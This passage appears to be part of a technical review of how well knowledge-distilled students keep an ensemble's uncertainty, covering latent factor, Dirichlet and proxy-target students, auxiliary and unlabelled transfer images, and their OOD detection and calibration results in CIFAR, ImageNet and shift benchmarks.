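Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, treated the ensemble's members as random draws from a distribution over functions, and trained the student to represent that distribution. The logits of member $m$ on input $x$ are

$$f_m(x) = \mu(x) + L\,Z_m\,\phi(x)$$

The student network outputs the average logits $\mu(x)$ and a low-dimensional vector $\phi(x)$, which had eight entries in the CIFAR experiments. $Z_m$ is a matrix of standard normal random numbers that differs between members but stays the same for all inputs. $L$ is a learned matrix that lets the logits of different classes vary together. The norm of $\phi(x)$ determines how much the members disagree. If it is zero, all members give the same logits, and doubling it doubles their spread.

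$Z_m$ is unobserved, so training alternates between two steps. The first estimates the likely values of each $Z_m$ from that member's logits and the current network. The second adjusts the network to make the members' logits more probable given those estimates. At test time, the student evaluates $\mu$ and $\phi$ once and draws new matrices to simulate as many members as the user wants. Hydra with linear heads has much the same structure, but it fits one fixed set of weights per member instead of a distribution over weights.

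#### What the design data are

In the paper, "design points" are the inputs on which the ensemble is queried, so the design data are the transfer set. In the regression experiments, Park and colleagues used the ensemble's own training data. They do not specify the design points for image classification, but a diagram in their conference slides shows one training set used for both the ensemble and the distillation, so the method appears to add no new inputs there either.

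Park and colleagues also derived a bound on the student's error that depends on this choice. If the functions involved are smooth enough, the error on a new input is at most the error at the nearest design point plus a constant times the distance to that point. The error is a distance between probability distributions that never exceeds 2, so the bound is uninformative for inputs far enough from every design point. They concluded that design points should resemble the test data, and suggested using held-out data from the training distribution.

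They tested the choice on one dataset, the prices of 506 Boston houses. They trained the ensemble on 45% of the houses, kept another 45% for distillation and tested on the remaining 10%. The alternatives included mixup, which creates new inputs by taking weighted averages of pairs of existing ones.

| Design points | Prediction error (RMSE) | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Houses that trained the ensemble | 3.23 | 2.63 |
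| Mixup of those houses | 3.59 | 2.80 |
| New houses | 2.88 | 2.48 |
| Mixup of new houses | 3.18 | 2.61 |

New houses worked best. Distilling on 40% of them, about 91 houses, gave a lower error (3.07) than distilling on all 228 houses from the ensemble's training set. But reserving houses for distillation leaves fewer to train the ensemble. The error was 2.67 in the main experiment, where 90% of the houses trained the ensemble and then served as design points. None of these tests included OOD inputs, and Park and colleagues did not repeat them on images.

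#### Detection and calibration

For images, they used CIFAR-10 to distill four networks into students of about 0.18 million weights. In the table, "Four small networks" means four separate students that each copy one member and have 0.70 million weights in total. The Dirichlet student used a newer training method than the original. AUROC is calculated from mutual information for every model, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data.

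| Model | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.940 | 0.860 | 0.940 |
| Four small networks | 0.039 | 0.129 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.796 |
| Hydra | 0.042 | 0.127 | 0.718 | 0.664 | 0.671 |
| Dirichlet student | 0.021 | 0.074 | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.846 |
| Latent factor student | 0.028 | 0.095 | 0.936 | 0.836 | 0.829 |

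The latent factor student nearly matched the ensemble on SVHN but was 11 percentage points below it on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The Dirichlet student did slightly better than the latent factor student on two of the three OOD sets and had a lower ECE, but it classified only 67.6% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with 79.7% for the latent factor student.

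Park and colleagues also report a "distribution shift" experiment, in which they reverse the numbering of the CIFAR-10 labels and retrain the last layer. The images stay the same, so the experiment does not test calibration on corrupted or unfamiliar images.

### Output format or inputs

The comparison between Hydra and the latent factor student is the best evidence here that the student's design matters. Both had about the same number of weights and apparently learned from the same images, yet Hydra's AUROC on SVHN was 0.718 and the latent factor student's was 0.936. This Hydra student had four linear heads, much smaller than the heads Tran and colleagues used, so the result may understate how well Hydra can perform.

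The two students also learned from different targets, since Hydra matches probabilities and the latent factor model fits logits. Members that predict 0.999 and 0.9999 differ by only 0.0009 in probability, but by 2.3 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities. The latent factor student therefore had much more variation to learn from on the same images. Some of its advantage may come from this change of scale, just as some of the credal student's probably comes from temperature. Training a Hydra student on logits would help to show how much.

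High AUROC is also weak evidence that a student has inherited anything from the ensemble. These transfer sets contained no SVHN house numbers, so each student's disagreement on them is extrapolated, not trained to match the ensemble's. The four small networks started from different random weights, and independently trained networks disagree on SVHN anyway, so their AUROC of 0.909 may owe little to the members they copied. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a Dirichlet student that quantified uncertainty better than its language-model teacher, and attributes this to side effects of early stopping or of the student's structure.

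Changing the inputs while keeping the design fixed makes a clear difference, as with Nam and colleagues' perturbed images and the ring of extra points around the spirals. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes a related failure in small language models that imitate a larger one. Without diverse data, their predictions converged until they had almost no disagreement.

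A student is thus limited both by what its output format can express and by what the inputs let it learn from the ensemble. These studies do not show which limit matters more on OOD images. Finding out would require training each type of student on each type of transfer set, with the same size, target scale and uncertainty score, and comparing its disagreement with the ensemble's on each image.

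## Distilling on unlabelled images from a second dataset

The ring of extra points that fixed the student trained on the spiral data has no equivalent for photographs, so Malinin and colleagues used a second set of photographs in the same 2019 paper.

They trained 100 networks on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. All the networks, including the students, were variants of VGG-16, a plain convolutional architecture they chose to keep the setting simple. The auxiliary images came from CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10, and from CIFAR-10 for the other two. The ensemble supplied the targets for every image, and the students trained on auxiliary images in the same way as the rest, with no label marking them as auxiliary. If the researchers used each full training set, auxiliary images made up half of the transfer set for the two CIFAR datasets and a third for Tiny ImageNet.

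They queried the ensemble on unaltered images, but trained the students on flipped, shifted and slightly rotated copies with the same targets. The students therefore learned how much the members disagree about the original image, not about the copy.

### OOD detection

The OOD test images came from LSUN (photographs of rooms and buildings), Tiny ImageNet or CIFAR-100. None came from the auxiliary set. The table gives the AUROC with mutual information as the score.

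| Training data | OOD test data | Dirichlet student, no auxiliary data | Dirichlet student, auxiliary data | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.922 | 0.938 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.888 | 0.906 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.838 | 0.865 | 0.884 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.772 | 0.805 | 0.817 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LSUN | 0.704 | 0.703 | 0.693 |
| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.767 | 0.753 | 0.788 |

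In the four CIFAR comparisons, the auxiliary images closed 59% to 73% of the gap between student and ensemble. Each student's figure is an average over three training runs, with a margin of two standard deviations. The margins overlap only for CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet, so the other three gains are probably real, though three runs is a small sample.

The auxiliary images did not help the students trained on Tiny ImageNet. Against LSUN, the student already scored slightly better than the ensemble, and the images did not change its score. Against CIFAR-100, they made its score worse by 0.014, which is also just outside the margins.

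One possible reason is that this ensemble is often unsure about familiar images too. It misclassifies 36.6% of the Tiny ImageNet test images, whereas the CIFAR-10 ensemble misclassifies 6.2% of its own test images. The Tiny ImageNet ensemble may therefore not disagree much more on auxiliary images than on familiar ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because the CIFAR-100 ensemble misclassifies 26.3% and its student did gain. Knowing how much the members disagreed on the auxiliary images would help to settle this, but Malinin and colleagues did not report it.

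In further tests with auxiliary data on the two CIFAR datasets, students distilled from 20 networks did better than those distilled from five, but larger ensembles brought no clear gain, so the method doesn't need 100 networks. The starting temperature mattered more, because distribution distillation worked properly only when training began at 5 or higher.

### What mean students gained

A student trained to match the ensemble's mean prediction can't represent disagreement between the members, but training on auxiliary images might still help it learn which inputs should get high-entropy predictions. The scores below use the entropy of the average prediction.

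| Training data | OOD test data | Single network | Mean student, no auxiliary data | Mean student, auxiliary data | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.913 | 0.890 | 0.886 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.889 | 0.869 | 0.865 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.756 | 0.738 | 0.806 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.705 | 0.685 | 0.742 | 0.766 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LSUN | 0.675 | 0.687 | 0.688 | 0.697 |
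| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.717 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.752 |

On CIFAR-10, distillation gave worse OOD detection than ordinary training on the labels, and the auxiliary images did not help. On CIFAR-100, they raised the mean student's OOD detection from below a single network's to nearly the ensemble's. All the mean students matched the ensemble's entropy on familiar test images, but their entropy on OOD images was too low, except for the CIFAR-100 student trained with auxiliary data. The paper calls some of these results curious and does not explain why the same method works on one dataset and fails on the other two.

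The Dirichlet student trained on CIFAR-100 and the same auxiliary images still did better against LSUN, scoring 0.836 by entropy and 0.865 by mutual information.

### When disagreement is worth copying

Only on CIFAR-100, of the three datasets, does the ensemble's disagreement detect OOD images clearly better than its entropy (0.884 against 0.824 on LSUN). On CIFAR-10 the two scores are nearly equal, so a student could lose all the disagreement and still match the ensemble's detection.

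Even the CIFAR-100 advantage depends on the architecture. Malinin and colleagues also tested ensembles of Wide ResNets, which are far more accurate than VGG-16, and there mutual information did worse than entropy in all eight comparisons. For CIFAR-100 against LSUN, mutual information scored 0.788 to entropy's 0.827. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, it scored 0.797, less than the 0.813 that a single Wide ResNet reached with its own entropy. A student that copied this ensemble's disagreement perfectly would therefore detect SVHN images less well with mutual information than an ordinary network does with entropy. The researchers did not distill the Wide ResNet ensembles, so the gains from auxiliary data were shown only for VGG-16.

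### Calibration on ordinary test images

Auxiliary images had a different effect on calibration. The table gives the ECE on each dataset's own test images.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.022 | 0.093 | 0.183 |
| Ensemble | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.038 |
| Mean student, no auxiliary data | 0.026 | 0.082 | 0.148 |
| Mean student, auxiliary data | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.149 |
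| Dirichlet student, no auxiliary data | 0.010 | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Dirichlet student, auxiliary data | 0.022 | 0.056 | 0.072 |

The Dirichlet student's ECE more than doubled on CIFAR-10, while its rise on CIFAR-100 was within the margins. But on CIFAR-10 its NLL fell from 0.25 to 0.24 and its error from 7.3% to 6.9%, so its predictions did not get worse overall.

The mean student improved again on CIFAR-100. Its ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.019, close to the ensemble's, and its NLL fell from 1.06 to 0.98, while its error hardly changed. Temperature scaling might have achieved much of this without any extra images, but the paper reports no results after scaling. It also reports no calibration results for corrupted or otherwise shifted images, so it doesn't show whether auxiliary data helps under dataset shift.

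### Why a Dirichlet fits badly where members disagree

Malinin and colleagues suspect that the Dirichlet student's calibration suffers because the members' predictions do not follow a Dirichlet distribution on images where they disagree. On familiar images, the predictions sit close together, and a narrow Dirichlet describes them well. On unfamiliar ones, they may form several clusters or a crescent, and no Dirichlet has that shape. The loss makes this worse because it becomes very large if the student gives almost no density to even one member's prediction. The student therefore widens its distribution until it covers them all, along with regions where no prediction lies.

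A small example shows the effect on the average. Suppose nine members predict (0.99, 0.01) and a tenth predicts (0.01, 0.99). The loss is lowest where, for each class,

$$\psi(\alpha_c) - \psi(\alpha_0) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ln p_{m,c}$$

where $\psi$ is the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$. The solution is roughly $\alpha = (0.74, 0.22)$.

| | Ensemble | Best-fitting Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of class 1 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
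| Total uncertainty | 0.342 | 0.540 |
| Expected data uncertainty | 0.056 | 0.273 |
| Disagreement | 0.286 | 0.267 |

The best-fitting student is much less confident than the ensemble because the loss depends on the logarithms of the members' probabilities, not on the average of those probabilities. Nearly all the excess uncertainty is data uncertainty. Each member is almost certain of its prediction, but the student's Dirichlet spreads its mass over uncertain predictions that lie between the members' predictions.

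The real students behaved similarly. On OOD images, the CIFAR-10 student was more uncertain than the ensemble, and auxiliary images raised its total and data uncertainty further. Unlike in the example, its disagreement was also too high. With auxiliary data, however, its disagreement histogram came to have a shape similar to the ensemble's.

None of this has to harm OOD detection, because a student that exaggerates its uncertainty on unfamiliar images still ranks them as more uncertain than familiar ones. But calibration can suffer. If the student learns wide distributions on half of its transfer set, some of that uncertainty may carry over to ordinary test images, which would explain the higher ECE on CIFAR-10. Malinin and colleagues suggest that a mixture of Dirichlets or a logistic-normal distribution would fit better, but they did not try either.

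### Prior Networks need to know which inputs are foreign

Prior Networks, which Malinin and Gales introduced in 2018, have the same Dirichlet output but learn without an ensemble. Their loss has two parts:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[L_{\text{in}}] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[L_{\text{out}}]$$

The first part rewards a narrow Dirichlet around the correct label on in-distribution inputs, and the second, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards a flat one on OOD inputs. The engineer must therefore decide in advance which inputs are OOD, and the network learns the same flat target for all of them. An ensemble instead gives each auxiliary image its own target, so members trained on pickup trucks can agree on an image of a similar truck.

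Malinin and colleagues trained Prior Networks on the same pairs of datasets. The networks trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, were the best detectors. They scored 0.958 by mutual information against both LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, where the ensemble scored 0.944 and 0.914. Prior Networks mostly did badly when CIFAR-10 was the OOD data. Those trained on CIFAR-100 scored 0.727 against Tiny ImageNet, below the Dirichlet student trained without auxiliary data. Those trained on Tiny ImageNet scored 0.595 against LSUN, not far above guessing.

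The paper acknowledges that CIFAR-10 was a poor choice of OOD data for these two datasets, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Prior Networks. But it also shows how much a poor choice harms each method. The auxiliary data lowered the Dirichlet student's AUROC by at most 0.014. The Prior Networks were poorly calibrated on all three datasets, with an ECE of 0.120 on CIFAR-10, 0.379 on CIFAR-100 and 0.391 on Tiny ImageNet. Flat targets on CIFAR-10 images probably made the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks underconfident on their own test images as well.

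Depth estimation from a single photograph shows a similar contrast. In *Regression Prior Networks*, Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues (2020) replaced the Dirichlet with a distribution suited to continuous outputs and trained models on either indoor scenes or street scenes. Each Prior Network used the other dataset as its OOD training data. The one trained on street scenes separated LSUN bedrooms from street scenes perfectly. With pairwise KL as the score, the one trained on indoor scenes had an AUROC of 0.199 on bedrooms and 0.003 on churches, so its disagreement was almost always lower on churches than on indoor scenes. Its total uncertainty did detect the churches, with an AUROC of 0.993.

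A student distilled from five networks on the indoor training images alone scored 0.806 on bedrooms and 0.952 on churches, better than the ensemble's 0.672 and 0.696. The researchers again attribute this to the student's distribution being too wide. The Prior Networks were also hard to tune, because a higher weight on the OOD loss improved detection but worsened the depth estimates.

### How far likeness explains the gains

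Auxiliary data could help only because it resembles the OOD test data. If so, the gains would be weak evidence that it also helps with kinds of images nobody anticipated.

The CIFAR results offer some evidence against this. Tiny ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, so its content is closer to the auxiliary sets than LSUN's rooms and buildings are. Yet detection improved almost as much on LSUN. The CIFAR-10 student gained 0.018 against Tiny ImageNet and 0.016 against LSUN, and the CIFAR-100 student gained 0.033 and 0.027. The CIFAR images include few scenes like those in LSUN, so the bound from the earlier section doesn't cover this case, and the students must have generalised.

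The auxiliary and test data are most alike in the Tiny ImageNet experiment that uses CIFAR-10 as auxiliary data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD test. Both CIFAR datasets come from the same collection of tiny photographs. The Prior Network scored a perfect 1.000 on CIFAR-100 but 0.595 against LSUN. It had evidently learned to recognise CIFAR images, perhaps from traces of resizing, since CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide and Tiny ImageNet images are 64.

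The Dirichlet student got worse on the same test. The only sign in its targets that CIFAR images were foreign was the members' disagreement, and the ensemble itself reached only 0.788 when that disagreement was used as the score. A close auxiliary set can therefore give a Prior Network a nearly perfect score that is a poor guide to its performance on other data. A distilled student gains only to the extent that the ensemble disagrees on the auxiliary images.

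This evidence comes from comparing different students. Malinin and colleagues did not train one student on several auxiliary sets, or test the CIFAR students on fresh images from their own auxiliary source. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, for example, so the results can't separate the effect of the auxiliary images' similarity to the training images from the effect of their variety.

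### Proxy targets for many classes

Training with the Dirichlet loss is also difficult when there are many classes. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, could not get it to start converging on ImageNet and traced the failure to the gradients for improbable classes.

Suppose there are 1,000 classes, the student starts with every $\alpha_c = 1$, and an ensemble member gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999 and spreads the rest evenly. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct class's logit is about 1,000 times as large as that on any other. With the Dirichlet loss, the gradient is 7.5 for the correct class and 8.6 for each of the 999 others, so training mostly fits how the members divide the remaining 0.0001 of probability.

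The remedy is to summarise the ensemble's predictions on each input as a single Dirichlet, the proxy target, before training the student. Its average is the ensemble's average. Its concentration comes from the members' spread $R$, a measure of disagreement called reverse mutual information:

$$\beta_0 = \frac{K-1}{2R}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p_m)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. Greater disagreement gives a smaller $\beta_0$ and so a wider target. The researchers then add 1 to every parameter for stability, and train the student to minimise the KL divergence from its own Dirichlet to the proxy. In this direction the gradient on the correct class stays dominant as classes are added.

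Ryabinin and colleagues distilled an ensemble of ten ResNet-50 networks in this way, using only the ImageNet training images. They did not test auxiliary data, but their result on ImageNet-O is relevant. This dataset consists of photographs of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet categories, selected because they fool an ordinary classifier. With reverse mutual information as the score, the ensemble's AUROC on ImageNet-O was 0.627. The proxy targets, computed from the ensemble's predictions on the same images, reached 0.629, but the student reached only 0.532.

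The Dirichlet format can thus hold the information needed for detection, though this is partly by construction, since the proxy's concentration comes from the same measure. The student failed to carry that information over from the training images to ImageNet-O. An obvious possible cause is that the transfer set lacked unfamiliar objects, but limited capacity or imperfect training could have the same effect.

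The loss was much smaller on other test sets. On corrupted ImageNet images, treated as OOD, the student scored 0.769 and the ensemble 0.775.

In English-to-German translation, where models choose among 40,000 word fragments, the student detected English sentences with shuffled words almost as well as the ensemble, scoring 0.971 against 0.974. On French input, it scored only 0.601 against 0.736. The transfer set contained neither kind of sentence, so how much worse the student gets at detecting an input depends on more than whether the transfer set included that kind of input.

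The proxy student was well calibrated under dataset shift even without extra inputs.

| Model | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, corrupted images | ECE, artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.048 | 0.113 | 0.213 |
| Ensemble | 0.023 | 0.045 | 0.098 |
| Mean student | 0.016 | 0.059 | 0.161 |
| Dirichlet student, proxy targets | 0.016 | 0.045 | 0.118 |

### Reruns with newer networks and generated images

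Two studies from 2025 repeated Dirichlet distillation as a baseline for their own methods. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the Dirichlet student with VGG-16 and the original training recipe had an ECE of 0.038, better than the mean student's 0.069, as in 2019. But the method is still hard to train on some newer networks. With pretrained ResNet-50 networks, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, against the mean student's 92.0%, and its ECE rose to 0.108, with a standard deviation of 0.081 between runs. Without the special learning-rate and temperature schedules, its accuracy was 74.6% with VGG-16 and 61.2% with ResNet-50.

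Park and colleagues trained their Dirichlet student with proxy targets. It had a low ECE but the highest NLL of any student on CIFAR-10, at 0.286.

Neither study added auxiliary images, so neither shows whether the gains reported in 2019 carry over to newer architectures. The Wide ResNet results give some reason to doubt that they do.

Generated images would be a natural substitute for a second dataset, because an engineer can make as many as needed and choose how far they depart from the training data. Stanton and colleagues set a partial precedent by using synthetic images in their experiments, but they did not measure OOD detection. An engineer would have to choose which images to generate, because realistic pictures of the training classes might leave the ensemble members in agreement, as the training images do.

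## Distilling on related unlabelled images under natural shift

A cat-or-dog classifier will sometimes be given a photograph of a dog breed that was missing from its training data. "Dog" is still the right answer, and the classifier should give it with a suitable level of confidence. For such cases, Li and Hoiem (2018) proposed G-distillation in *Reducing Over-confident Errors outside the Known Distribution*. It trains the student to match the ensemble on both the training images and unlabelled images related to the task. They published a revised version as *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2020). All their test images have valid labels, so the results concern calibration under dataset shift, not the OOD detection that auxiliary images improved on CIFAR.

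### Four tasks with unfamiliar ages, breeds and species

Li and Hoiem divided the images for each task into familiar ones, which they used for training and testing, and novel ones, which they used only for testing.

| Task | Familiar images | Novel images | Unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Ages 18 to 59 | Under 18, and 60 or over | CelebA (celebrity faces) |
| Cat or dog | 20 dog and 9 cat breeds | 5 other dog and 3 other cat breeds | ImageNet |
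| Mammal, bird, fish or herptile (reptile or amphibian) | Half of ImageNet's animal classes | The other half | COCO (everyday scenes) |
| Which of 20 kinds of object are present | PASCAL VOC | COCO | Places365 (photographs of places) |

The shift is mildest in the object task, because VOC and COCO both consist of photographs from Flickr, collected in similar ways.

The ensemble consisted of ten ResNet-18 networks that Li and Hoiem pretrained on Places365 and fine-tuned on the familiar images. They avoided pretraining on ImageNet because it contains many of the supposedly novel animals. The unlabelled set was about a quarter the size of the training set, so it made up a fifth of the transfer set.

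With $F$ for the labelled training images and $G$ for the unlabelled ones, the student's loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{|F|+|G|}\Big[\sum_{x\in F\cup G} L_{\text{dis}}\big(\bar p(x), q(x)\big) \;-\; \lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in F}\ln q_y(x)\Big]$$

where $L_{\text{dis}}$ is the cross-entropy between the ensemble's average prediction and the student's, both softened with a temperature, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Leaving out $G$ gives plain distillation. Both are forms of mean distillation.

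### NLL and ECE on familiar and novel images

A single network did much worse on novel images. In the gender task, its error rate rose from 2.8% to 14.7%. Its predictions with at least 99% confidence were wrong for 0.5% of familiar faces and 6.0% of novel ones.

The next table gives the single network's NLL and the percentage by which each method reduced it. A negative percentage means the method made NLL worse. Li and Hoiem clipped all probabilities to the range 0.001 to 0.999, so no image could add more than 6.9 to the total.

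| Task | Images | Single network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble | Plain distillation | G-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Novel | 0.542 | 26% | 33% | 33% | 38% |
| Gender | Familiar | 0.083 | 12% | 24% | 8% | 13% |
| Cat or dog | Novel | 0.423 | 30% | 46% | 22% | 27% |
| Cat or dog | Familiar | 0.053 | 23% | 40% | −13% | −18% |
| Animals | Novel | 1.128 | 23% | 32% | 24% | 26% |
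| Animals | Familiar | 0.326 | 13% | 22% | 7% | 14% |
| Objects | Novel | 0.128 | 0% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Objects | Familiar | 0.086 | 0% | 4% | −1% | −2% |

Temperature scaling here means one ordinary network with a temperature fitted to familiar validation images. The ensemble's members are scaled in the same way.

The unlabelled images helped by two to five percentage points on novel images in the first three tasks and made no difference in the fourth. G-distillation beat temperature scaling on novel images in every task except cat or dog. In that task, both students were also worse than the untreated network on familiar images, partly because they made more mistakes. Their error rates on those images were 1.8% after plain distillation and 2.1% after G-distillation, compared with 1.6% for the untreated network.

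The corresponding reductions in ECE were:

| Task | Images | Single network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble | Plain distillation | G-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Novel | 0.109 | 20% | 29% | 21% | 31% |
| Gender | Familiar | 0.013 | 73% | 36% | 41% | 31% |
| Cat or dog | Novel | 0.078 | 23% | 46% | 26% | 31% |
| Cat or dog | Familiar | 0.010 | 64% | 79% | 55% | 41% |
| Animals | Novel | 0.187 | 37% | 57% | 45% | 49% |
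| Animals | Familiar | 0.048 | 75% | 50% | 66% | 56% |
| Objects | Novel | 0.010 | 2% | 7% | 10% | 7% |
| Objects | Familiar | 0.005 | 2% | 3% | −31% | −41% |

In all four tasks, G-distillation lowered ECE more than temperature scaling did on novel images but did worse on familiar ones. Using the unlabelled images also made calibration on familiar images slightly worse than with plain distillation in every task, by at most 0.005.

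None of the methods solved the problem. After temperature scaling, the gender classifier's ECE was 0.004 on familiar faces but 0.087 on novel ones.

### Whether the students beat temperature scaling

Li and Hoiem concluded that temperature scaling was the best method that needs only one quick evaluation per image, and that neither student consistently outperformed it. This is a little harsh on G-distillation, which had a small, irregular advantage on novel images. But that advantage isn't worth much, because G-distillation requires training eleven networks, while temperature scaling requires one network and one extra number.

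The advantage in the gender task also looks fragile. When Li and Hoiem repeated the task with DenseNet-161, a larger network, G-distillation had an NLL of 0.356 on novel faces, and a temperature-scaled single network had 0.355. But the unlabelled images helped more than before, since plain distillation had an NLL of 0.412.

The results in their 2018 version were more favourable to temperature scaling. The scaled network had an NLL of 0.328 on novel faces, better than G-distillation's 0.337, but the 2020 version reports 0.400 for the scaled network. The 2020 version gives 0.328 as the result of choosing the temperature on a mixture of familiar and novel faces, so the temperature in the earlier comparison was probably chosen using information that an engineer would not have.

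That number still shows that one ordinary network, made less confident on every face alike, could do better on novel faces than the distilled student. Li and Hoiem checked this more generally by varying the temperature of every method and plotting NLL on novel images against NLL on familiar ones. At some temperature, the single network matched or beat either student. Much of the students' gain may therefore come from lower confidence overall rather than from better identifying the images that warrant low confidence.

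Temperature scaling the students also affects the results. In most tasks their fitted temperature was below 1, meaning that they were underconfident on familiar validation images, and scaling would have made them more confident on all images. Li and Hoiem left the students unscaled in those cases. Scaling would have raised G-distillation's NLL on novel images from 0.337 to 0.369 for gender and from 0.307 to 0.379 for cat or dog. It would have raised plain distillation's NLL to 0.416 in both tasks, so the unlabelled images help with or without scaling.

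### Possible reasons for the small gains

**The unlabelled set was small.** The animal task had 1,000 training images in each of four classes, so the student saw only about 1,000 unlabelled photographs, whereas Malinin and colleagues used a whole second dataset. The student's unlabelled photographs still made up a fifth of the transfer set, and Li and Hoiem did not try other sizes, so this explanation remains open.

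The students learned only the ensemble's average prediction. NLL and ECE depend only on that average, so learning only the average can't explain the results, and a good score here doesn't show that the student kept the ensemble's disagreement.

One possible explanation is that the unlabelled images were unlike the novel ones, and Li and Hoiem favour a version of it. In a toy experiment, they trained networks on points from the left and lower parts of a square and tested them in the upper right, where plain distillation did not reproduce the ensemble's behaviour. When they used unlabelled points that covered that region, the student did about as well as the ensemble. They suggest that real photographs work less well because nobody can sample the space of novel images so densely.

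The four tasks fit this only loosely. CelebA's faces closely resemble the novel faces, and the gender task gained the most. But the cat-or-dog task gained about as much, although most ImageNet images show neither cats nor dogs. ImageNet does include many dog breeds, probably some of the novel ones, because Li and Hoiem excluded only the individual test photographs. If so, the student had an advantage in the task where it lost to temperature scaling.

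Irrelevant images may also be poor distillation inputs. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes work by Fang and colleagues in which OOD data helped distillation once they had mapped it towards the teacher's training distribution. This mapping suits a student that needs reliable labels, but it could also move the images into regions where an ensemble's members agree.

**The ensemble was itself overconfident.** Li and Hoiem describe no scaling of the ensemble before distillation, so the students apparently learned from uncalibrated predictions. Without scaling of any kind, NLL on novel images was:

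| Task | Ensemble | Plain distillation | G-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.455 | 0.364 | 0.337 |
| Cat or dog | 0.286 | 0.332 | 0.307 |
| Animals | 0.930 | 0.921 | 0.868 |
| Objects | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.122 |

In three tasks, plain distillation already matched or beat the ensemble's NLL, so a more faithful copy would not have lowered it. The student trailed the ensemble only in the cat-or-dog task, where the unlabelled images closed about half the gap. This is the best evidence in these results that the images helped the student copy the ensemble more faithfully, as intended. The further gains on gender and animals must have another source. They may arise because the unlabelled images have only soft targets, with no label loss pushing the student towards certainty.

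One remedy is to calibrate the ensemble before distilling it. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) supports this for ordinary image classifiers, where temperature scaling an overconfident teacher made the student more accurate and better calibrated. Li and Hoiem's scaled ensemble reached 0.363 on novel faces and 0.229 on novel pets, so its predictions would have been better targets than the ones the students apparently had.

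**The ensemble members may have disagreed too little for a student to learn much from their disagreement.** They shared their pretraining and differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and in the randomness of fine-tuning, so they probably disagreed less than fully independent networks would. In the object task, the unlabelled images came from Places365, which every member had already seen in pretraining. Li and Hoiem did not report how much the members disagreed on any of the unlabelled sets.

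The small number of classes may also have mattered, since a prediction over two classes contains only one free number. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the uncertain teacher*, distilled text classifiers after making the teacher less overconfident, and found that this helped most in tasks with many classes. With 77 classes, their smaller student reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 80.8% under ordinary distillation. With four classes, the figures were 94.1% and 94.3%. These accuracies were measured on ordinary test data, so they are only indirect evidence about calibration under shift.

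### Later tests of parts of the comparison

Later researchers have tested parts of this comparison, but not the whole. *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* (2020) compares distillation with temperature scaling for recognising names in German text. Scaling a single model left it less well calibrated than an ensemble, while scaling a distilled student further improved its calibration. Distillation and temperature scaling are therefore worth trying together, although a temperature fitted to familiar data made Li and Hoiem's students worse on novel pets and faces.

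In *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (2020), a student that predicts a normal distribution over the members' logits had an ECE comparable to the ensemble's on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Ryabinin and colleagues' proxy-target student also matched its ensemble on corrupted images, but not on artistic renditions, which are closer to the natural shifts considered here.

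*ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) provides the broadest evidence on natural shift, comparing more than 30 distillation methods and data treatments on five datasets. On PACS, which tests classifiers on a style of picture missing from training, such as cartoons or sketches, ordinary distillation raised a small network's accuracy from 76.0% to 81.1%. Most of the more elaborate methods did no better on average, and the benefits of soft targets and data augmentation shrank sharply under shift. The teacher was a single ResNet-50, so the study could not test whether students keep an ensemble's disagreement.

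*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) tested several ways of training on unlabelled data without distilling from an ensemble. On iWildCam, a wildlife-photograph benchmark with a natural shift, many of them gave similarly small improvements in both calibration and robustness.

Temperature scaling is still a hard baseline to beat on data similar to the training set. In *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026), neural students distilled for tabular data had an ECE 0.02 to 0.04 higher than their teacher's, and temperature scaling on a small validation set removed most of the difference. Those tests did not include dataset shift.

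## Moving images to where ensemble members differ

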